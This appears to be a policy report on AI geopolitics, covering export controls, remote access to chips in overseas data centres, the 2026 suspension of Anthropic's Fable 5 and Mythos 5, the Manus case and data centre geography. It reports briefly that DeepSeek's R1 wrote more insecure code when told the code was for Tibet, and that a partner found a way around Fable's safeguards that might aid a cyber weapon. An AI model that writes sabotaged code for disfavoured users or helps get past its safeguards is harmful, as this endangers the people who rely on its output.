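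Political training can affect more than a model's political answers. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the code R1 wrote under normal conditions had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for a system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't find evidence that DeepSeek had intended this, and the increase may be a side effect of training the model to react badly to certain words.

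These studies measure the content of models' answers, but it is much less clear how those answers affect readers. Most people use chatbots for homework, work and everyday advice, and may never ask about Taiwan. The effect could be larger in schools or news services, where one model's account of history might reach millions of people who didn't choose it.

### Training and finance

Training teaches people to use one country's products. An engineer who learns on Huawei equipment will probably recommend it later, and one who learns on Amazon's cloud will find Amazon easier to use. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "has been making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills. WAICO could expand this work, but it hasn't published results, so it isn't yet known whether its trainees go on to buy Chinese products.

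Finance matters most to countries that couldn't otherwise afford a data centre. American companies in the exports programme can get referrals to federal lenders, and Chinese state banks have long lent money for telecoms networks that Huawei builds. A loan that can be spent only on technology from the lender's country can win a contract for that country's companies even if a rival's product is better.

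The clearest case of AI supply changing a foreign company's behaviour is that of G42 in the UAE. In December 2023, its chief executive said that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, in a deal that the Biden administration had helped to negotiate. The United States got G42 to break with Huawei by making the supply of chips conditional on it, before delivering most of them, so switching costs had little to do with the decision.

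### Modifying, mixing and bargaining

Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of its developer's influence. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered these questions and reasoned about as well as the original. However, retraining can remove only the biases that someone has thought to look for.

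Singapore's Sea-Lion programme took Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further in Southeast Asian languages. It also offers a version based on Google's Gemma. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen models, Singapore would lose only later improvements.

Using models from several suppliers is easier still. When Chesky praised Qwen, Airbnb's customer service system used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. A company that can switch models can reject a price increase or drop a model whose answers it dislikes. Countries can switch models too, but they have few alternatives to Nvidia for the most advanced chips.

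Rich buyers can also bargain. In announcing the Qatar deal, the Commerce Department referred to an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, including Qatari investment in the United States. Much of the money flows from Qatar to the United States, which also gives Qatar some influence over Washington.

These defences take engineers, computing power or money, and countries where AI use is growing from the lowest level often have little of these. A small ministry may be able to download Qwen but unable to check what it refuses to discuss in the local language. The ministry may also prefer a ready-made package from the US or China, because a single supplier will install everything, train the staff and handle repairs.

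## American and Chinese rules that bind companies abroad

The United States and China both tell companies in other countries what they may sell and to whom. Most American rules apply to advanced chips, because nearly every factory that makes them relies on American tools or software. China has used its control of rare earths to impose such rules, and in 2026 it ordered Meta to give up Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. A state can't normally enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent, so extraterritorial rules, which govern conduct outside a state's own territory, work mainly on companies that need something the state controls.

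### The foreign direct product rule

Under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad with American technology can need a US export licence even if they never enter the United States. The rule dates from 1959 but became a major tool only in 2020, when Washington used it to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a data centre in Malaysia. The seller has to answer four questions:

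1. Did the factory use American technology? The rule covers a chip that comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a plant whose major equipment does. Almost all advanced chip factories use American machines.
2. Is the chip on the US control list? The most powerful AI chips are.
3. Does the rule cover the destination? For AI chips, it now covers the whole world.
4. Does this country or buyer need a licence? If so, the seller must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security. For Malaysia, the answer has usually been yes since 19 November 2026, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

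The bureau can fine companies that break the rule. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than seven million drives, which it had made abroad with equipment covered by the rule. A foreign company with no American assets can ignore a fine, but the bureau can also blacklist it, which cuts it off from American suppliers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China. The bureau exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls on such machines.

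### The country tiers of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration issued worldwide export rules for AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The United States and 18 allies could buy chips fairly freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off. Most other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, faced limits.

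The bureau set these limits in units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800. The standard limit for a middle-tier country was 790 million units through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved data centre companies could buy more.

A company's nationality mattered as well as its location. According to the legal news site JD Supra, companies headquartered in allied countries could seek a "universal" authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, while those from most other countries could seek only a "national" one. The system also covered the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models.

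The tiers never took full effect. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the requirements, two days before most of them were due to begin. It formally removed them in November 2026.

Companies were unsure which older US export rules still applied. In May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement for advanced chips covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any country, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy these chips, but it could still rent them from a local data centre.

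### Renting chips in overseas data centres

Renting computing power over a network was legal because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that it isn't an export. The customer receives only the results of the computation, not the chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains this history.

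On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to close this gap. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an "interim final rule", meaning it is already binding but the bureau may revise it. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

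The rule controls the chips, not their rental. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud company, which would be roughly 100 times the threshold.

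The requirement applies worldwide and covers later changes of use. A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian banks and then rents them to a Chinese AI company may need a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

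*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports a large exception for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. ByteDance could benefit, since TikTok depends on such a system. The exception may be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos or train a language model.

The second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. This requirement can cover chips made in Taiwan because the bureau kept one part of the January 2025 system, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

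Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Most went straight from the factory to other countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centres use.

Wong said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials carry out checks. Singapore had already helped with a check in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a local data centre company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Two weeks after the new rule, a senior American official praised this cooperation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). Malaysia had introduced permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips in July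 2025, but the United States still put it on the list.

Countries have a strong reason to help prevent evasion of American rules. Stan reports that if they tolerate it, Washington may punish them with import restrictions, further licence requirements or blacklisting.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

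### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

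The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign customers could use Anthropic's older models in the meantime, but they had no warning and no way to keep the new ones. American customers also lost access, though the order wasn't aimed at them.

If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, it might have cut off only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies may also need controls on software that automatically sends requests to a restricted model. For example, an American bank with engineers in India might have to block them from an internal tool that uses the model.

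David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only a few minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on export regulations that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

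Export controls are hard to apply to remote use of an AI model because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses borders as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, partly because existing law didn't clearly cover it. A Harvard Law Review essay also expresses doubt that the regulations fit the case.

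Later in 2026, the government set up a broader framework for early access to new models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system and notes that the government hasn't published the framework. It is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Foreign customers therefore can't easily judge how likely another sudden withdrawal is.

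### China's rare earth licences

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, chipmaking equipment and hard drives. In April 2025, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Shortages soon followed abroad, and in May Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week.

In October 2025, China announced a much wider rule that resembled the American ones. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1% of their value, or if the company had made them with Chinese rare earth technology. A $10,000 machine could therefore need a licence if it contained $10 of Chinese rare earths. The comparable American rule usually covers foreign-made goods exported to China only if American content exceeds 25% of their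 value.

The Chinese rule was also aimed at AI. Officials would review applications case by case if the material was for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

The truce of November 2025 suspended these Chinese measures for a year, before the requirements for most foreign-made goods were due to begin. It also suspended the American rule that extended the blacklist to subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended, and China's was due to end the next day. China's April 2025 licence requirements stayed in force, so it could still refuse direct exports.

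### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. It began as a product of Butterfly Effect, a startup that Xiao Hong founded in China. It attracted worldwide attention when it launched in March 2025. Weeks later, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect at a valuation of about $500 million.

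By mid-2025, the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its staff in China. The move made it easier to work with American investors and models, but it didn't change the founders' nationality or where they had developed the original technology.

Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus, formally a Singaporean company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China.

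In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that China had barred Xiao and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, from leaving the country, months before the State Council issued its new exit rules.

In April, China's economic planning agency used its security review of foreign investment to prohibit Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. Manus later became independent again, but Meta's staff would still know anything they had learned about how it works.

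China could enforce the order because it had leverage over both companies. Two of Manus's leaders were in the country. Meta's social networks are blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers brought the company about $18 billion in 2024, 11% of its revenue. Meta never said publicly that this revenue influenced its decision, so it is only a plausible reason for the company's compliance.

The case makes moving to Singapore a less attractive way for Chinese founders to sell their companies to American buyers. Founders might instead start their companies abroad, before they have staff or technology in China for officials to claim.

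### What each measure depends on

| Measure | What it depends on | How the state enforces it | How companies can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip rules | American tools in foreign factories | Fines, blacklisting and refusal of future chips | Smuggling, hidden ownership, small unlinked data centres, Chinese chips |
| American order on closed models | A developer in the United States that controls access | An order to the developer | Open-weight models or suppliers elsewhere |
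| Chinese rare earth licences | China's share of refining | Refusal of export licences | Stockpiles, other mines and refineries, magnets that need less of the metals |
| Chinese order on Manus | Founders, technology and business ties in China | A ban on the sale, with travel bans as pressure | Starting a company outside China |

The order on closed models works fastest, because one company can cut off every customer within hours. Chip rules are weaker after delivery, because a chip already in Malaysia keeps working whatever the US government decides. The bureau therefore has to rely on inspections and the threat of withholding the next shipment. Rare earth controls take effect more slowly, because foreign factories can use up their stocks first.

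Open-weight models are the hardest to control because nobody can recall them once they are released. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at other points. Chips are one such point, since anyone who runs a large model needs them.

### Security and the search for substitutes

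The United States justifies the remote-access rule by arguing that limits on selling chips to China achieve little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in Malaysia. The argument is convincing about the gap, but the bureau's announcement includes no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent, so it is hard to judge how much the rule will slow them down. China also cited national security for its October 2025 rare earth rule, which covered materials with real military uses, but the quick suspension suggests that bargaining was at least part of its purpose.

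Critics think such rules push other countries to find substitutes. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the June order sent foreigners the message "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Total sales of American AI wouldn't be enough to test the critics' prediction, because demand is growing almost everywhere. Better evidence would be foreign customers who left American models, or added a second supplier, and gave the withdrawal as their reason.

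In older cases, companies and countries did find substitutes for restricted goods. After Congress tightened controls on American satellite technology in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites without the restricted American parts and sold some to China. When China cut rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and reduced its dependence on China, which still supplied about 60% of Japan's rare earths a decade later, down from about 90%.

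The risk for Washington is probably greater with models than with chips, because models are easier to replace. If Huawei's chip production grows enough to supply foreign buyers, countries that now need American licences will have a more realistic alternative.

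## Whether geography matters less

Distance matters much less for digital products than for goods. A government in Nairobi can use an AI model from Beijing or San Francisco as easily as one from a neighbouring country. Some analysts therefore argue that geography no longer decides which states can influence each other, but AI still depends on chips, electricity and data centres in a small number of places, and governments still give orders to the companies that run them.

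### The argument in steps

The full argument combines ideas from several writers:

1. Data and AI models cross borders at almost no cost.
2. Whoever supplies them learns about the users and can threaten to cut them off.
3. Influence therefore depends on a country's position in a network and not on how near it is.
4. Distant countries get drawn into the rivalry between the suppliers.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) is the best-known account of how a network gives a state power. It points out that many networks grow unevenly, until a few hubs handle most of the traffic. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut adversaries out (the chokepoint effect). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but it disconnected several Iranian banks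 in 2018 after the United States reimposed sanctions.

Geography can still matter in Farrell and Newman's theory, because a state can gain from a network only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it.

In *Digital Empires* (2023), the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes how the United States spreads its way of running the digital economy through its technology companies, China through the infrastructure it builds abroad, and the European Union through its regulations. Europe's influence is a problem for the network argument, because Europe owns few digital hubs. Foreign companies follow its rules because they want to sell to people there.

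Recent work applies the argument to AI. A paper listed in CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* warns that governments that depend on foreign AI companies could find their access "conditioned, restricted, or revoked" when politics change. It says full independence is out of reach for most countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no country is completely self-sufficient in AI.

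"Geography" can mean distance, territory or jurisdiction, and any of these could become less important without the others doing so. If a bank in Jakarta uses a model that runs in Virginia, distance is the 16,000 kilometres between them. Territory is the land where the chips, power stations and buildings are, in this case in the United States. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, companies and property, which determines who can order the model's owner to hand over the bank's data.

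### Distance

Trade in goods falls steeply as distance grows, partly because of transport costs. Digital products have no transport costs, so they are a good test of whether distance matters for other reasons. *Why the Digital World Isn't Flat* (Watabe, 2026) summarises a study of more than 6,000 games on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Doubling the distance between two countries might halve their trade in goods, but it reduced sales of games by only about 7%. At these rates, increasing the distance from 1,000 to 8,000 kilometres, which is three doublings, would reduce trade in goods by about 88% and sales of games by about 20%.

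The remaining 7% comes from buyers, since publishers don't charge distant customers more. Distance matters more for new games, probably because reviews take time to spread from the home market. It also matters more for text-heavy role-playing games than for simple action games, even in translation. AI models may not follow the same pattern. Developers everywhere hear about a new model within hours, which should weaken the effect of distance. But chatbots work almost entirely in text, which could strengthen it.

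Grewal's *Does Gravity Matter for Trade in Intermediate Services?* finds that across 48 economies between 2010 and 2019, trade in services fell with distance about as much as trade in goods. This seems to contradict the result for games, but services include transport, repairs and other work that people often have to do on site, so the finding is a poor guide to software.

Digital products also have few sellers and many scattered buyers, as the network argument predicts. Stojkoski, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Digital Product Trade through Corporate Revenue Data*, found that exports of digital products come from fewer places than exports of goods, while imports are spread more evenly. They estimated this trade at $956 billion in 2021, almost three times the 2016 figure. Their data leave out AI chatbots. They also credit each sale to the seller's nearest subsidiary with enough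 revenue, so their estimates can't be used to test the effect of distance itself.

Data still has to travel along physical routes. *International Trade in Data on the Subsea Internet Cable Network* (Jeon and Rysman, 2025) reports that more than 99% of international data traffic uses undersea cables. The capacity in use between world regions grew about a thousandfold from 2002 to 2020, while trade in goods grew less than threefold. TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2026* reports that worldwide demand tripled between 2020 and 2024, although growth is slowing.

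Jeon and Rysman measured how concentrated this traffic is by squaring each route's percentage share and adding up the results. The total would be 10,000 if one route carried everything. It fell from about 6,000 in 2002 to under 3,000 in 2020, but trade in goods was less concentrated, at about 1,500. Their model suggests that cables keep data flows concentrated. With the cables of 2020, the flows in 2012 would have been about 20% more concentrated, while changes in demand alone would have made them 7% less concentrated.

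Countries on the main routes can gain from this. As late as 2020, no major cable linked Europe and South America, so traffic between them passed through other regions such as North America. Communication between a Brazilian and a Portuguese company could depend on cables that landed in the United States. This supports the claim that position in a network matters. A direct cable between Brazil and Portugal opened in 2021.

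Distance also causes delay, but too little to matter for most uses of AI. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in a glass fibre, so a signal from Jakarta to Virginia and back needs at least 160 milliseconds. A chatbot often takes several seconds to answer, so few users would notice. A 160-millisecond wait before every movement would be a much bigger problem for a factory robot. Enxhi Leka, of the French business school IMT-BS, found that companies tend to store data close to their customers to reduce delay, although technology companies and large firms care less about distance.

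Political relations may matter more than physical distance. *Digital Interdependence and Power Politics* (Oppenheimer, 2025) finds that international security influences data flows even though sanctions and tariffs usually exempt internet connections.

### Territory

The supply of AI chips depends heavily on Taiwan. Most of the chips in the world's AI data centres come from Nvidia, and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore reduce the supply of chips to buyers on every continent, however easily models cross borders. The most advanced chip factories also need machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make.

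Data centres are less concentrated than chip factories but still absent from most countries. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between where compute is located, which country's companies own it and which country's companies designed its chips. It examines nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe and finds 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips. ITPro reports where these clusters are, and The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports who runs them.

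| | AI clusters located there | AI clusters run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe (locations: EU only) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | Not covered |

At least 61 of the American companies' clusters must be outside the United States. The EU has slightly more clusters than either the United States or China but owns few of them. The study covers only public clouds, so it misses the private data centres of companies such as OpenAI and Meta, and it also misses small local providers.

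By ITPro's count, the clusters are in 33 countries, nine of which have only chips suited to running models, not training them. Brazil is the only South American country on the list, and South Africa is the only African one. An earlier survey, *Compute North vs. Compute South* by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, called countries with chips for training the "Compute North", those with chips mainly for running models the "Compute South", and the rest a "Compute Desert".

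Counting clusters makes AI look more evenly spread than it is, because clusters vary in size. The United States has a fifth of the clusters but most of the world's AI compute. Broad regional totals also hide differences. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific account for over 90% of the AI compute that leading companies are projected to build. They also produce most of the world's economic output, so the figure alone doesn't show unusual concentration.

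Of the physical resources AI needs, China is strongest in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge investment in power could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how far power can make up for a lack of chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the centre has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

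They worked from satellite images. The number and type of cooling units indicate how much heat a building can remove and so how much power its computers can use. Blurred fans and what looked like water vapour suggested which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips were inside. The result is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

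China has enough power for a data centre as large as Colossus 2, but not enough chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about fourteen sites the size of Huawei's at Horinger, where the computers have 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Fourteen would need about 2.4 gigawatts, a tenth of the data centre capacity China already has. They would also need about 1.5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but Cottier and Bye estimate that the company had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

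The comparison of single sites exaggerates the national gap. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, not fourteen, and at least two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger. The gap is still wide, and in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

Chinese companies can also rent compute abroad, which seems to support the claim that territory matters less. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts this rented compute at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. The report's forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 may be too high, because it came out three weeks before Washington's remote-access rule. Companies can use rented machines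 in another country only for as long as the governments involved allow it.

Data centres are also exposed to the dangers of their location. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes Gulf data centres as dependent on power grids and cables in a region at war. Damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 disrupted a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia and Europe. After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine protected its critical government records by moving them to American clouds abroad, away from the invading army.

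### Jurisdiction

International law gives states several grounds for claiming authority over a data centre. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens on its land. The nationality principle also allows it to give orders to its own citizens and companies abroad. The American and German governments can therefore both claim authority over an American-owned data centre in Germany.

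A dispute over emails stored in Ireland shows how these principles can conflict. In 2013, American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016 because the law the investigators relied on didn't cover data stored abroad. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities require American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) says China's National Intelligence Law probably has a similar effect on Chinese companies.

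The nationality principle gives the United States wide reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of the value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes less information.

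The true American share may be higher than 48%, because no operator could be identified for projects worth 36% of the total. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran 75% by value. That figure is probably too high, since news reports are more likely to name Amazon than a small local company.

Governments can respond by keeping data at home. A data localisation law requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country, while a transfer restriction sets conditions for sending it abroad. By 2024, 172 countries and autonomous regions had rules that restricted or complicated sending personal data abroad. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) tested whether such rules change where companies build data centres. It rated national laws from 0 (no rules on transfers) to 6 (officials must approve every transfer).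 The EU scores 4 and China 6.

They then compared data centre openings before and after countries adopted a law at least as strict as the EU's, which 71 of the 158 countries in the study had done. Openings did not measurably change in most countries, but they rose by about a third in economies that mainly serve consumers, where companies handle a lot of personal data. Without the laws, these countries would have had roughly 22% fewer data centres.

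The study can't completely rule out other causes, but its result is more convincing because openings of cryptocurrency data centres did not increase. These centres process little personal data, so the laws shouldn't affect them. The effect on other data centres was stronger where electricity was cheap, so a law works better when a country also has suitable physical conditions. Strict rules can reduce the total computing that companies buy while increasing the amount they do locally.

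A localisation law can bring machines under local law, but a foreign owner is still bound by the law of its home country. Governments increasingly recognise this. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many now want full control over how a cloud operates, and some insist on majority local ownership. Companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia sell products that promise more national control, but Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these often only change the form of a country's dependence.

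Host countries also influence which foreign companies they depend on. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the data centres of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They found 316 groups of data centres in 37 third countries (counting Hong Kong as one), of which 219 were American and 97 Chinese. Countries that imported more from one power hosted more of its groups of data centres. But those that had been in a military dispute with it since 1990 hosted fewer, even after the researchers accounted for trade. Taiwan, for example, imports much more from China than from the United States but had only American data centres among those mapped.

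They conclude that trade and the host countries' own choices explain this pattern better than pressure from Washington or Beijing. Governments can block a foreign data centre on their territory, and because there are two groups of suppliers, they can do so without giving up cloud services. This weakens the claim that distant states are simply drawn into the rivalry. The evidence covers only 37 countries at one date, though, and the pattern can change quickly. Malaysia and Thailand had only Chinese clouds in the 2023 data, but Amazon has since opened data centres in both.

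Measures taken in 2026, such as China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus and the American rule on remote access to chips, also make it hard to argue that jurisdiction matters less. However, more than one government can now often claim jurisdiction.

### One model used in three ways

Suppose Chile's labour ministry wants to use DeepSeek's R1 to summarise applications for unemployment benefits. The ministry could send the applications to DeepSeek's online service, run the model in an American-owned data centre in Chile, or download the weights and run the model on its own machines.

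| | DeepSeek's online service | American-owned data centre in Chile | The ministry's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the data | DeepSeek, and Chinese authorities if they demand it | The operator in principle, and American or Chilean authorities with a legal order | The ministry and Chilean authorities |
| Who can cut access | DeepSeek or either government | The operator or either government | Only Chile, though Washington could refuse replacement chips |
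| Whose law applies | Chinese law, and Chilean rules on sending data abroad | Chilean and American law | Chilean law, and American export rules for the chips |
| Hardware the ministry needs | Ordinary computers | Ordinary computers, since the operator has the chips | A server with about eight Nvidia H200 chips |

DeepSeek's online service is the easiest option to start using and gives the Chinese side the most information and control. If the model runs in an American-owned data centre, DeepSeek receives no data, but the US government gains a legal way to obtain the data, even if the provider promises to store it locally. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee American authorities would never obtain French data.

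The ministry would have the most control if it ran the model itself, but this takes more equipment and skill. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Eight H200 chips together have 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves room to process the applications. The ministry would also need engineers and a secure building. DeepSeek publishes much smaller versions that run on a laptop, but they are less capable.

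The model and the distance between Chile and China are the same in all three cases, but China's leverage ranges from considerable to almost none, depending on where the machines are and who owns them. The evidence therefore supports only the claim about distance, out of the three, and distance still has a small effect. A country can influence distant users through AI only if it has chips, data centres or companies within reach of its laws, and users who can run a model themselves are much harder to influence.

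## How other states copy, join or avoid the competition

Governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf now recruit AI researchers, pay for data centres and warn about falling behind, much as the United States and China do. In their own documents, they tend to justify this by citing economic growth or their dependence on foreign suppliers, most of them American. They rarely cite the US-China rivalry. Few of these governments want to pick a side, but American control of the best chips limits how far they can avoid doing so.

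### Recruiting researchers from abroad

Several recruitment schemes began in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting research grants and fighting with leading universities. That May, the European Commission set aside €500 million for 2025 to 2027 to draw researchers to the EU. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called doubts about free and open research a "gigantic miscalculation" but didn't name the United States.

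Britain followed in June 2025 with a £54 million fund to cover moving and research costs for 60 to 80 people over five years. That is £675,000 to £900,000 per person, an amount a top AI researcher at an American company can earn in a year or less.

Canada's scheme is much larger and more openly aimed at people in the United States. The government's November 2025 budget included up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. It also promised a faster immigration route for holders of the American H-1B visa, less than two months after Trump raised the fee for new petitions. When Canada offered a permit to H-1B holders in 2023, applicants filled all 10,000 places within two days.

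South Korea has to keep its own researchers as well as recruit from abroad. In a 2025 survey of 200 members of the Korean Academy of Science and Technology, 61.5% had received a job offer from abroad in the past five years, and most of those offers came from China. In November 2025, the government said it would bring in 2,000 researchers from abroad by 2030.

Singapore began competing for talent before Trump's second term. Since January 2023, it has offered a five-year work pass to people who earn at least S$30,000 a month. Its 2023 AI strategy aimed to triple the number of AI specialists to 15,000.

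These schemes show competition but not hostility, since they attract people and don't stop anyone from leaving. Most cover all of science, so little of the money may reach AI. There is little evidence of results. Applications from the United States for the EU's grants to senior scientists rose about fivefold in 2025, but only to a little over 100, and many applicants won't win a grant or move.

### Public money for AI

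Governments outside the two leading powers have also announced large AI programmes, though the totals cover different periods and purposes.

| Programme | Announced | Public money | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years | Cheap access to chips, Indian models, training |
| Japan's AI and chip plan | November 2024 | At least ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | Chip factories and AI |
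| South Korea's AI budget | November 2025 | About ₩10 trillion ($7 billion) for 2026 | Chips, models and AI in industry |
| EU AI gigafactories | July 2026 | Up to €10 billion ($11.4 billion) | Computing time in up to seven data centres |

In the Gulf, state investment funds own many of the AI companies, which makes public spending hard to separate from commercial investment. Saudi Arabia's Humain, for example, belongs to the state's main investment fund.

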